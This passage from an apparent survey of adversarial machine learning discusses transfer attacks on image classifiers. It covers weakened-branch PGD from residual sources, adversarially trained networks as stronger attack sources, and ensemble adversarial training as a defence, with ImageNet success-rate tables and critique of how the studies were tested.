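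They tested this on ImageNet with ten-step PGD and a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the attacks fooled Inception v3, a convolutional network without residual shortcuts.

| Source model | Ordinary PGD | PGD with weakened branches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

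The method helped with every source. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer better when the source has more shortcuts, and the results within each family fit this. But the success rates of ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 differ by almost seven points even though both have 16 residual blocks, so the type of block matters too. Shallow sources did better against the shallow VGG-19, while deeper sources tended to do better against deeper targets.

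This finding gives defenders little reason to remove shortcut connections from their own networks, because the attacker chooses the source model and can use a public residual network whatever the target's architecture.

### Robust networks as sources of attacks

Awad and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes a network a better source of transferable attacks. They generated attacks using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small architectures, then tried them on both versions of eight larger ones. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

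| Source of the attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained source networks produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target, and the difference was largest when the target was adversarially trained too. Awad and colleagues think such networks rely more on the shapes of objects and less on fine texture. An attack on these shared features would then work on many networks. Their evidence, a set of maps showing which pixels influence a prediction, makes the explanation plausible but does not test it directly.

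They warn of an "ecosystem risk", in which defending one model could make others easier to attack. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested transfer far outside the protected range. The defended networks had trained against perturbations of up to 2/255, and the transfer attacks were eight times as large. Even at 5/255, none of the 36 networks kept more than 13% accuracy under white-box PGD-20. A test at 2/255 or 4/255 would be much more informative about the risk to a defended system.

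Adversarially training a private model gives an attacker nothing new, because robust models are already public and an attacker can train one. Publishing the weights of another robust model could add to the risk, especially if that model resembles the systems under attack. The more immediate concern is testing, because a transfer test that uses only source models without adversarial training can make a defended network look much safer than it is.

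The detailed results also show that attacks between adversarially trained networks transferred better within an architecture family than across families. Attacks from convolutional sources left other convolutional networks with 9% accuracy on average and the one transformer target with 19%. Attacks from the transformer source left convolutional targets with 24% and the transformer with 7%. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) recommends combining convolutional networks and transformers in one system, because a single perturbation is unlikely to fool both. Awad and colleagues' figures suggest that this would help, but much less at a budget of 16/255 if the attacker uses a robust source.

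### Ensemble adversarial training

In 2018, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a defence against transfer attacks. Some of the adversarial examples used in training come from other, already trained networks. The network cannot weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradients, a common failure in one-step adversarial training. It also learns from the kind of example that a transfer attacker would send.

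Wu, Wang and colleagues tested an Inception v3 trained this way. Ordinary PGD attacks built on ResNet-152 fooled it 12.5% of the time, about half the rate for the undefended version. Weakening the branches raised the success rate to 31.6%. The attack succeeded 52.6% of the time when it also averaged gradients over shifted copies of the image, and 87.7% when it used three source networks at once. None of these sources was an Inception network. The budget was again 16/255, so the defence may work better against smaller perturbations.

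Awad and colleagues' results suggest adding adversarially trained networks to the sources used in training, since attacks generated on those networks transfer best. The defence would still cover only attacks similar to those from the chosen sources. Ordinary adversarial training with a strong white-box attack is already meant to cover transferred examples within the perturbation budget, so examples from other networks are most useful when the training attack is weak.
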